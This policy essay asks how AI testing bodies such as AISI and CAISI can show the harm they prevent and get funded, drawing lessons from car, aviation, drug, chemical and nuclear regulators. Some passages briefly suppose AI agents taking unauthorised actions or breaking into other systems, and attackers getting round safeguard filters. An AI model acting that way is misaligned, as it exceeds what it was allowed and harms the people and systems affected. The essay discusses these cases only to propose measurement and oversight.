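By August OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Companies rarely ask the government to examine them more closely, and there are two plausible explanations for this request.

OpenAI may want better tests. Government testers can use classified information that the company lacks, and may find a flaw before it hurts a customer or becomes a scandal. A respected evaluation could also reassure buyers, and if rivals took the same tests, they would find it harder to gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. If that is OpenAI's motive, its interests and the public's mostly coincide, though it is fair to ask whether a user fee should cover part of the cost.

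The less flattering explanation is that a well-funded but voluntary tester may help companies avoid stricter rules. CAISI cannot block a release, and the House bill would bar anyone from using information a company gave it to regulate that company. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are also leading work on a broader draft law that would establish CAISI in law and override many state AI laws. A company could support a larger CAISI hoping Congress would accept it in place of the state rules. Like AISI, CAISI may hesitate to criticise companies whose permission it needs.

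OpenAI would want CAISI's budget to grow whether it mainly wanted better tests or mainly wanted protection from regulation, so its support for the budget doesn't show which motive is stronger. Its response to proposals that would constrain it would be more informative. A company that mainly wanted better tests should be willing to accept publication of the results once any flaws found have been fixed, and perhaps a legal duty to provide access, whereas one that mainly wanted protection from regulation would support the funding but resist these conditions. In either case, appropriators should treat OpenAI's endorsement as weak evidence that testing prevents harm, because a government test can help the company win customers even if it finds nothing.

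## Road, aviation and medicine regulators that can count some of the harm they prevent

Neither AISI nor CAISI can say how much harm it has prevented, but some older safety bodies can. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that the agency's safety standards for American vehicles prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019. Aviation and medicines regulators have weaker evidence of the harm they prevent, but far more than any AI testing body has.

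### Cars built just before and just after a change

When a carmaker adds an air bag to an existing model, the cars built just before and just after the change are otherwise nearly the same. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* explains how NHTSA, where he worked, has compared such cars since 1975 to estimate how much each safety feature lowers the risk of death.

The analyst has to allow for other differences between the two groups of cars, such as how far people have driven them. One way is to use crashes in which the feature makes no difference as a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older cars had 200 driver deaths in frontal crashes and 100 in crashes where the car was hit from behind, while the newer cars, which have a frontal air bag, had 120 and 80. At the old ratio of two to one, the newer cars would have had 160 frontal deaths instead of 120, so the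 air bag reduced frontal deaths by 25%.

Once NHTSA knows a feature's effectiveness, it can work back from the people who died to the number who would have died without it:

deaths without the feature = actual deaths ÷ (1 − effectiveness).

In Kahane's example, 381 drivers died in frontal collisions with other vehicles. All wore seat belts, and their cars had air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags reduce such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Seat belts reduce such deaths by 42%, so without belts as well, 879 would have died. If the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died. The three features therefore saved 619 lives.

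NHTSA did this for the deaths in its national record of fatal crashes, which goes back to 1975, and extended the model to earlier years. Kahane's total was 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. The agency's latest figure, for 1968 to 2019, is more than 860,000.

Most of the benefit of vehicle safety equipment does not show up in the ordinary death count. Deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012, a drop of 23%. But Americans drove much more by 2012, and Kahane estimates that 49,214 people would have died that year if vehicles had still had 1960 equipment and nobody had worn a seat belt. On that estimate, safety equipment prevented 56% of those deaths.

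Nobody can name the people who survived because of the equipment, and Kahane calls the assumption that they exist "a leap of faith". The leap is fairly small, because the effectiveness figures come from real crashes and NHTSA includes a feature only if its effect is statistically significant. A larger assumption is that people would have driven the same way without the equipment. Kahane points out that if deaths had risen towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, which would have prevented some of those deaths. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drive less carefully. A study of who survives a crash would not count any extra crashes this caused.

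Dividing the credit between safety features is also partly arbitrary. Kahane's model removes the newest equipment first and estimates that seat belts saved 15,485 lives in 2012. NHTSA's official estimate, which compares actual deaths with those expected in the same cars if nobody had worn a belt, is 12,174. Credit is similarly hard to divide when AISI and a developer find the same flaw, but the two seat belt estimates differ by about a quarter, and the total for all features is the same whatever order the model removes them in.

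### What carmakers would have done anyway

Some carmakers fitted air bags before they had to, so not every life saved by air bags can be credited to NHTSA. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates each standard's effect from voluntary adoption, using the share of new vehicles that already had the equipment just before NHTSA first proposed the rule. If that share was 30% and every vehicle eventually had the equipment, the paper counts 30% as voluntary and credits the rule with the other 70%.

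Over 52 years, the equipment cost about $1 trillion and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion, mostly from avoiding early death and lost quality of life. Simons and colleagues attribute 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's rules. NHTSA was less careful in its press release, which credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths, even though the $17.3 trillion it cites includes $6.4 trillion from equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily.

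Even the 63% is probably too high. The method assumes that voluntary use would have stayed at 30% if NHTSA had done nothing, but popular features tend to spread. If carmakers would have reached 60% on their own, the rule would account for the equipment in 40% of vehicles instead of 70%. Some early equipment that the study counts as voluntary may not have met the later standard, which is a smaller error in the other direction. Still, the study tries to estimate how much of the improvement would have happened without NHTSA, which no AI testing body has done for its own work.

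NHTSA also publishes its crash test results so that buyers can compare models. Carmakers can respond by improving cars beyond what the law requires. Kahane's total includes lives saved by such improvements in passenger cars, though NHTSA's evaluations found no life-saving effect in light trucks. The passenger car result is encouraging for CAISI, which has stopped publishing its reports, because it is evidence that a tester without power over a particular design can still change it by publishing. However, publishing a working jailbreak could help an attacker, while revealing a car's weak bumper doesn't help anyone cause a crash.

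### Accidents per million flights

Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025 (51 accidents on 38.7 million flights), down from 1.42 in 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body (IATA, 2026). These figures cover only larger aircraft on commercial flights. Dividing by the number of flights keeps a year from looking more dangerous just because there were more flights.

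Deaths on board rose from 244 to 394 over the same two years, even though the accident rate fell. Two crashes, in India and Washington, caused more than three-quarters of the 394 deaths. Safety officials therefore learn more from the accident rate than from a yearly death toll. The rate also includes accidents such as damaged landing gear and tails scraping the runway.

The rate also makes comparisons possible, though they can mislead. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while other airlines had 2.55. But airlines that choose to undergo the audit, and pass, were probably safer to begin with. To measure the audit's effect, IATA would need to compare the same airlines before and after they joined the register, using airlines that joined later as a control.

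The accident trend also depends on what counts as an accident. IATA includes an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so some accidents now count that would once have been too minor, and the long-term improvement is slightly greater than the figures show.

### Reports that nobody punishes

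American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, asked NASA to collect the reports because people would report more if the regulator did not know who they were. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

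The FAA has similar programmes. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway at an airport without a control tower, and reported it voluntarily. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) explains that investigators found a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew saw only those on the taxiway. The FAA learned of the danger without a fatal accident, and fixing the lights removed it for later crews.

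Such reports are voluntary, so their number is a poor measure of safety. Automatic records from radar and onboard equipment are a better measure, but a regulator can fail to use even excellent records.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Michigan Public (2025) reported that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, when 944,179 commercial flights arrived or departed. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

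The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the FAA had not acted on this evidence. The NTSB's chair told Congress that an FAA system had automatically generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). FAA reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the reports as a near collision. Controllers at the airport had identified the eventual collision site as dangerous and proposed changes to the helicopter routes, but met resistance inside the FAA.

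The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also blames the route design and the army's poor monitoring of its own flights. The board wants the FAA to define close encounters precisely and publish a database of them. With a standard definition and public figures, outsiders could have seen how unusual the airport was and asked why nobody was moving the route.

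### Who made American flying safer

In 1997 the FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studies accident and incident data and recommends improvements that airlines adopt voluntarily. The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Its *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) credits CAST alone with the reduction in one passage, but in another it credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

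Flying was becoming safer long before CAST existed. MIT News reported that a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found that the worldwide risk of death per boarding has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the risk at one death in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. The risk therefore fell by 42% in the last decade before CAST and by 52% in the next.

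If American risk would have halved anyway, the existing trend accounts for 50 of the 83 percentage points, and CAST for at most 33. This estimate is rough because the trend is for the whole world and the 83% is for the United States. It also cannot separate CAST's effect from that of everything else that changed after 1997.

The small number of crashes makes the 83% uncertain. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 380 deaths in American airline accidents in 1996, one in 1998, three in 2008 and 52 in 2009, so comparing only 1998 with 2008 would show deaths tripling. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) uses a steadier measure, which adds up the proportion of people on board who die in each accident. A crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5 planeloads, whatever the size of the aircraft. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the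 total at 13.9 planeloads over 23 years, or about six a decade. One more crash without survivors would raise a typical decade's figure by a sixth.

Better aircraft deserve much of the credit. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits, has a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in this finding, since it made the aircraft for most of the newest generation's flights, and newer jets may also belong to richer airlines with better training. But the difference is large and is based on more than 293 million flights.

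The regulator deserves some of the credit for better aircraft, because the FAA has to approve each new design before airlines can use it, and American law made collision avoidance systems compulsory on airliners. Nobody has estimated which improvements aircraft manufacturers would have made without a rule, as Simons and colleagues did for cars. CAST's contribution is easiest to see in frequent, minor events. After voluntary reports showed that ground-proximity alarms were going off when there was no danger, CAST recommended changes and the number of reported false alarms fell. An analyst could check that result within months, but would need decades to find the effect on crashes.

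### Thalidomide and the cost of caution

A medicines regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. If it approves a harmful drug, doctors may connect their patients' injuries to the drug. Harm from delay is much harder to see, because a patient who dies while a useful drug is still under review looks like any other patient who died of the disease.

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe that doctors also gave for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law then let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and repeatedly sent the application back. She learned of British reports that the drug damaged nerves, and asked whether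 it was safe in pregnancy.

In November 1961 German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its maker withdrew it in Germany. More than 10,000 children worldwide are thought to have been born with these defects. The FDA knows of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors unapproved tablets for their patients.

The harm thalidomide did in other countries shows roughly how much Kelsey prevented. In Britain, by the usual estimate, it harmed about 2,000 babies in about three and a half years on sale. The United States had between four and five times as many births, so the same rate of use over the same period would have harmed about 9,000. But Merrell could not have started selling the drug before November 1960, when the FDA's 60-day review period ran out, and would probably have stopped when the Germans did a year later. A year of sales at the British rate gives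 about 2,600. The number depends on how quickly American doctors would have adopted the drug, but any plausible figure is far higher than the 17 American cases.

The thalidomide case is about as close as prevention gets to a natural experiment. People in Britain and America were similar, the injury was distinctive and otherwise rare, and Britain allowed the drug to be sold while the United States did not. The comparison shows that one refusal prevented great harm, but not that an agency does more good by refusing more drugs, because Kelsey's colleagues may have held up valuable medicines for equally sensible reasons.

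Thalidomide prompted Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could no longer sell it simply because the FDA had missed a deadline. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to measure what the law cost patients. He used data from before 1962, mainly on the size of the market, to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted almost no fall, but the actual number fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from what people had paid for earlier ones. After subtracting the benefit of keeping bad drugs off the market, he concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines.

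Critics replied that the 1962 law was only one possible cause of the decline. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere, and the easiest discoveries of the post-war years may already have been made. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that much of the American decline had other causes, but the American fall was twice as steep, and the three researchers concluded that regulation had probably doubled the cost of developing a new drug.

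Others objected that Peltzman valued drugs by their sales, which show what a drug is worth only if doctors know whether it works. Congress had passed the law because doctors often did not know. When the FDA reviewed drugs approved before 1962, it found that about three in ten were ineffective. A fall in the number of new drugs does little harm if most of the missing drugs would not have worked.

Heart drugs called beta blockers illustrate both mistakes. British patients got several of them years before Americans did, and critics of the FDA argued that the delay had caused thousands of deaths. But one of the British drugs, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. It had never gone on sale in the United States. Any estimate of the harm done by American caution has to subtract the harm that practolol would have done there.

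Peltzman's exact figure has not held up well, but his central question still matters. A regulator that counts only the harm it prevents will always conclude that it should be stricter, so an AI body with the power to delay models should also have to count the harm those delays cause.

### What AI testing could copy

These regulators can measure prevention because the harm is frequent enough to count, products stay the same long enough to study, and some people go without the protection. It also helps that somebody has to report what happens and that the regulator can change the product. AI testing bodies have almost none of these advantages, but governments and companies could create some.

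Smaller AI failures are already frequent, though catastrophes, with luck, never will be. A company knows how many tasks its AI agents carry out, so it could report unauthorised actions per million tasks, much as IATA reports accidents per million flights. If an agent took one unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks and a repair halved that rate, the company would expect about 100 incidents in the 10 million tasks before the repair and 50 in the 10 million after it, a difference too large to put down to chance. AISI could then show that its findings had made agents safer in this respect, though the result would apply to catastrophes only if they had similar causes. Everyone would also have to use the same definition of an unauthorised action for years.

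Electronic stability control and curtain air bags were already in new cars by 2002, but NHTSA had to leave them out of its 2004 study because those cars had not yet been in enough crashes. Governments cannot stop frontier models from changing, and a model may be obsolete before anyone has collected comparable data. Studying safeguards instead of models would help, since a company may carry the same filter from one model to the next. But an effectiveness figure for a filter would go out of date much sooner than one for an air bag, because attackers learn to get round filters.

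Companies could create comparison groups quite easily. A developer with a new safeguard against fraud, for example, could turn it on for a random half of its users for two weeks and count the successful misuse in each half. That would be more reliable than comparing old cars with new ones. But it would be indefensible to withhold a safeguard against biological weapons from half of users. The developer should protect everyone at once, and researchers would have to rely on simulated attacks.

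AISI could use a lottery to measure the effect of its own tests. The institute will always want to examine the most capable models, so comparing all tested models with untested ones would repeat the problem with audited airlines. But it cannot test every less capable model thoroughly. If it chose among those at random, an analyst could later compare how many serious flaws outsiders found after release in the models it tested thoroughly and in the rest. A few dozen models would be enough to detect a large effect on common flaws, but far too few to detect an effect on rare ones.

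Comparing countries is a less promising way to value AI testing than the thalidomide case suggests. A drug harms the people who take it, and border controls can keep most of the supply out of a country. But an attacker in a country with weak AI rules can use a model against a hospital in a country with strict ones, so both countries may suffer equally. Comparisons work better for harm to the user, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, provided that companies offer different versions in different countries or release a model in one country months before another.

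Compulsory reporting is the easiest condition to create, because it takes only a law and somewhere to send the reports. Police record fatal crashes whether or not the carmaker wants them to, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its agent broke into another system. A law alone would not produce complete records. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports an international treaty required for 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa.

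Aviation combines compulsory reports of accidents with confidential reports of near misses, which NASA collects. AISI could collect similar reports for AI. Because it cannot punish anyone, engineers at AI companies might tell it about near misses that they would hide from a regulator. It would have to warn others about the dangers without identifying the people who reported them, which is harder in an industry with a handful of leading companies than in one with thousands of pilots.

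Parliament or Congress could also give a public body the power to stop a dangerous release, at least within its own borders. This would make repairs more likely and prevention easier to measure, because a refusal or a new rule has a date and a stated reason. Simons and colleagues could divide the credit between NHTSA and carmakers only because they knew when each rule was proposed and who had already complied. When AISI gives confidential advice that a company is free to ignore, outsiders usually cannot tell what the company already planned to do.

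If AISI could block releases, however, engineers would have less reason to confide in it. Aviation avoids this conflict by having NASA collect the reports and the FAA enforce the rules. A government could likewise leave testing and confidential reports with AISI and give another body the power to block a release. That body should publish how long it delayed each model and what it found, so that researchers could later estimate the cost of the delays, as Peltzman did for drugs.

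## How safety bodies stay funded when prevented harm cannot be counted

Most safety bodies get funded without proving how much harm they prevent. They have to prove different things to different funders. Legislators who approve the money each year want a reason to renew it, while firms that pay fees want a service, usually a prompt licensing decision. The burden of proof is heaviest for a regulator that must put a monetary value on harm before it can order a safety measure.

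### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is one of the closest American parallels to an AI testing body. It investigates the causes of explosions and toxic leaks at industrial sites and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules. It has fewer than 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's. Its investigators study accidents that have already happened, which ought to make their work easier to defend than testing for dangers nobody has seen.

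By January 2026 the Trump White House had tried to abolish the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests, and Congress had refused every time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The White House tried a sixth time in its fiscal 2027 budget. Because an agency's request has to match the president's, the board asked for $0 in its *Budget Request FY 2027*.

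The official reasons for proposing to eliminate the board have varied. For fiscal 2026, the White House budget office said it wanted to "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government", The Spokesman-Review reported. A year later, it said it wanted to streamline government. Officials then told Oregon Public Broadcasting that the board was unconstitutional because it is independent of the president, and that it duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety regulators (Sherwood 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*).

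Even a perfect estimate of the lives the board has saved would not answer the constitutional objection. The charge of duplication does concern results, because the charge is that someone else would have found the same causes. The board's staff reply that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters, which slightly overstates the case. The two regulators also send people to accident sites, but mainly to find out whether anyone broke a rule. They have less reason to ask why an accident happened at a plant that followed all the rules.

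### The board's defence

The board's chair, Steve Owens, defended it in a June 2025 video by arguing that preventing a single catastrophe would save far more than the agency's yearly budget, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases New Video, "Safety Pays Off"* (2025). The arithmetic of this break-even analysis is sound. Explosions at a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas, in 2019 did $450 million of damage on the site and $153 million to nearby homes and businesses. Together, those sums would fund the board for about 42 years at $14.4 million a year.

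Owens began with "if" but ended by stating as fact that the board "more than pays for itself", without showing that it had prevented an accident on that scale. His case is still better than AISI's, because he can base the cost of a disaster on real ones instead of guessing.

The Chemical Safety Board's other evidence is its recommendations. A counter on its *News Release Sign Up* page lists 1,047, of which the board has closed 927, or 89%. In January 2017 it had closed 76% of 788, according to an archived copy of its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. The board also closes some recommendations that the recipient rejected or that no longer apply, so not every closed recommendation was adopted. The number marked "Closed - Acceptable Action" is a better measure of adoption, because that status means the board has judged that the recipient finished the work and met the board's aims.

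Even that count gives all recommendations equal weight. The Chemical Safety Board recently gave this status to a molasses company for adding a decomposition temperature and similar warnings to its safety data sheets. In 2006 the board asked the workplace safety regulator for a national standard on combustible dust, which can explode when it hangs in the air. The standard would have covered thousands of factories. In 2008 a dust explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 people. ISHN, a trade magazine, reported that there was still no standard eight years after the board's request, and the regulator dropped the project in 2017.

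The Georgia explosion is good evidence that the board had identified a real danger, but it does little to show the value of a body that can only make recommendations. AISI would be in the same position if a developer ignored its warning and the harm followed.

### The outcome for fiscal 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, the House of Representatives proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. They agreed on $14 million, which the president signed into law on 23 January (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). This was $400,000 less than the year before, but a good result for an agency that the White House had wanted to close.

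The House bill for fiscal 2027 again cut the board's budget to about $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On 26 May 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The town's representative, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, sits on the committee that was about to vote on the bill. Eight days after the rupture, the committee adopted her amendment to restore the $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026).

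The Longview deaths changed where and when the cut was reversed, and such visible harm probably helped save the board's prevention budget. But the board might have got the money anyway, because it had recovered from an almost identical House cut the year before without any such disaster.

The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) confirms the $14 million in the House committee's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own text in November, but Congress has not passed a full-year bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that one senator on the committee expected at best another stopgap until February or March.

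Funding alone may not keep the board working, because a president who cannot persuade Congress to abolish it can leave its seats empty. By law the board should have five members, whom the president nominates, but it has had two since July 2025. The inspector general who oversees it listed this among its main management problems (AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026)). Both members' terms end in February 2027.

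The board has survived on legislators' goodwill, which several things help it win. The accidents it investigates happen in particular towns, each of which has a representative, and its reports and videos are public. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* reported that some people in the industry it investigates also opposed its abolition. CAISI has industry support too, from companies such as OpenAI, but it has stopped publishing, and its work isn't tied to particular towns whose representatives might defend it.

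### Cuts to the American cyber defence agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a much larger agency, has fared worse. It helps defend federal networks, power grids and other essential systems against cyberattacks, on a budget of nearly $3 billion. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed cutting that budget by $707 million. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, noticed that the detailed budget appendix showed a cut of only about $360 million, and found no explanation for the difference.

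The White House accused CISA of poor management and of being "more focused on censorship" than on protecting critical systems, not of failing to stop cyberattacks. The censorship charge refers mainly to CISA's work on election misinformation, which was a small part of what it did and which it had already ended. CISA would have had to answer for that work even if it could have listed every attack it had prevented.

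In the previous budget round, the White House had asked for a cut of about $491 million, while members of both parties in Congress preferred a cut of $134 million. By the spring of 2026, Congress had still not passed a full-year budget for CISA's parent department, and the agency was running on temporary funding. It already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, although legislators had not yet agreed on how much to cut.

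This suggests that an AI testing body's other work can put its funding at risk. AISI's narrower focus on security disappointed some campaigners but removed the most obvious political target. CAISI may be making itself more vulnerable by planning to promote American values, because a later administration with a different idea of those values could treat that work as a reason to cut the whole centre.

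### Fees from reactor owners and drug companies

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gets most of its money from the firms it regulates. In fiscal 2025 it billed them more than $300 an hour for work on a particular licence or inspection. It also charges an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor towards shared costs such as writing rules. The law requires these fees to cover nearly all of the budget, apart from some excluded activities. In fiscal 2025 the budget was about $944 million, and fees covered more than four-fifths of it.

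Reactor owners pay the NRC's fees because they cannot run a plant without a licence. They may complain that the NRC is slow or expensive, but no one asks it to show each year how many meltdowns it has prevented.

The NRC still depends on Congress, which sets its total budget and then subtracts the fees. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the NRC, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it became less adversarial towards the industry. The agency soon moved towards a lighter style of inspection, although it had other reasons to do so. Firms can therefore pressure a regulator through its appropriation as well as its fees.

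Fees changed the FDA more visibly. By the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge for each application, provided the fees added to its regular appropriation rather than replacing it. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines for its reviews. It hired hundreds of reviewers. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. An application that includes clinical data now costs more than $4 million.

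Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and the drug companies negotiate new targets. The current version expires in September 2027. Restrictions on how the fees can be spent have mattered as much as their size. At first the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale, so it hired many more reviewers while the staff who looked for side effects depended on tax money. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002 and removed most of what was left in 2007.

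An AI company paying for tests would likewise want results before its launch date, and would care much less about paying someone to watch the model for the following year.

### Whether fees bend decisions

The best-known evidence against the drug fees concerns the deadlines that came with them. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 27.8.

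FDA staff replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and that the difference was not statistically significant in the agency's own data. Carpenter and other colleagues corrected the data and in 2012 still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. A reviewer can keep asking for more evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, but doing so now means missing a target.

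The overall record is less alarming. The Government Accountability Office found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to dangerous drugs at 56,000 at most, assuming that every drug the FDA approved under the fee system and later withdrew would otherwise have stayed off the market. Those figures depend on how one values earlier access, but even half the low estimate of the benefit would exceed the highest estimate of the harm.

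Almost none of this isolates the effect of the money. A government could set deadlines for a taxpayer-funded agency, or charge fees without setting deadlines. Carpenter's results are mainly a warning against hurrying reviewers, which is a serious concern for AI testing because developers release models every few months and a test that finishes after the launch has lost much of its value.

A better experiment on payment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants, reported in 2013. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when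 it was above it. Those under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their emissions.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeated measurements. But it shows that industry can fund inspections without corrupting them if firms don't control who inspects them or on what terms. A private AI tester is in an uncomfortably similar position to the ordinary Gujarati auditor, because the developer hires the tester and can decline to hire it again.

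### The price of a radiation dose

The NRC comes closest to proving that it prevents harm when it wants to impose a new safety measure on an existing reactor. Its backfit rule, which took its modern form in the 1980s, requires the measure to increase protection substantially and by enough to justify the cost. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise most of its regulations, so details of the test may change, but the method is a useful model.

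The NRC measures harm to a population in person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year. If 1,000 people receive one rem each, the total is 1,000 person-rem. The agency's 2022 guidance values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 prices. This figure is the value of a statistical life, about $9 million, multiplied by the estimated chance that one rem will lead to a fatal cancer or similar harm, about 5.8 in 10,000.

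Suppose a severe accident would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem, and an upgrade would cut its yearly chance from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. The reactor has 20 years left to run. Ignoring discounting and damage to property, the upgrade is worth

2,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 20 × $5,200 = $10.4 million.

The NRC could justify a $3 million upgrade, but not if the accident were ten times less likely to begin with, because the benefit would then be $1.04 million.

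Low estimates of accident risk weakened the case for new safety equipment even after three reactors melted down at Fukushima. In 2012 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended filters on the emergency vents of similar reactors, at about $16 million a reactor. The benefits they could express in dollars were less than the cost because their risk models put the chance of such an accident so low. The staff argued that factors such as uncertainty in the models justified the filters anyway. The commissioners required stronger vents but did not order the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the plan to write a rule on filtering.

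Under an exception to the backfit rule, the NRC can order a measure without weighing its cost if it decides the measure is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The cost test applies only to safety beyond that minimum. The test covers individual orders, so the NRC does not have to use it to justify its own $944 million budget.

An AI regulator could use this kind of test for frequent harms. If a safeguard cost a developer £2 million a year and prevented 500 frauds with an average loss of £6,000, it would prevent £3 million in losses and be worth requiring. A randomised trial on the developer's users could estimate how many frauds the safeguard prevents. For biological weapons or loss of control over AI, there is no equivalent of the person-rem and no tested estimate of their probability, so a company's lawyers could dispute every figure. Those dangers would have to come under something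 like the adequate protection exception, with a minimum standard set by Parliament or Congress without claiming to have calculated it.

### Proposals for paying for AI testing

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, based its proposals for overseeing the most capable AI models on the FDA. It recommended mandatory fees for AI developers and enough money for the regulator to commission outside testers, so that neither the regulator nor the testers would depend on a developer's goodwill. Given the results of the Gujarat trial, this combination looks right.

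In Britain, banks and other financial firms already pay such charges to fund the Financial Conduct Authority, and large online platforms pay for Ofcom's work on internet safety. The European Commission charges very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for supervision, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing. That would be a strange result for AI, where a company can spend heavily on a dangerous model while losing money. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, contained no similar charge for general-purpose models.

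AISI could not simply start charging companies for tests, because they give it access voluntarily and might stop if they had to pay. Charging for each test would be especially unwise because a developer could save money by submitting fewer models. An annual levy on all large developers that sell in Britain would avoid this problem, but it would require an act of Parliament.

The small number of payers would be a problem even then. If five developers split AISI's £66 million equally, each would pay £13.2 million. If one left the British market, the others would each pay £16.5 million, and ministers would take a threat to leave seriously. The NRC can spread its costs over more than 90 reactors, none of which can move abroad, yet Congress has still had to cap the annual fee to stop it rising for the remaining owners as plants close. A government could reduce the pressure on AISI by paying the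 levy into general revenue and funding the institute separately under a fixed settlement.

Another approach is to require testing by law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for a compulsory evaluation programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Such a law would give the testers work that Congress could not easily ignore and make a fee easier to collect, but it would not guarantee their budget. The Chemical Safety Board has a legal duty to investigate serious chemical releases, yet the president has asked six times for it to receive no funding.

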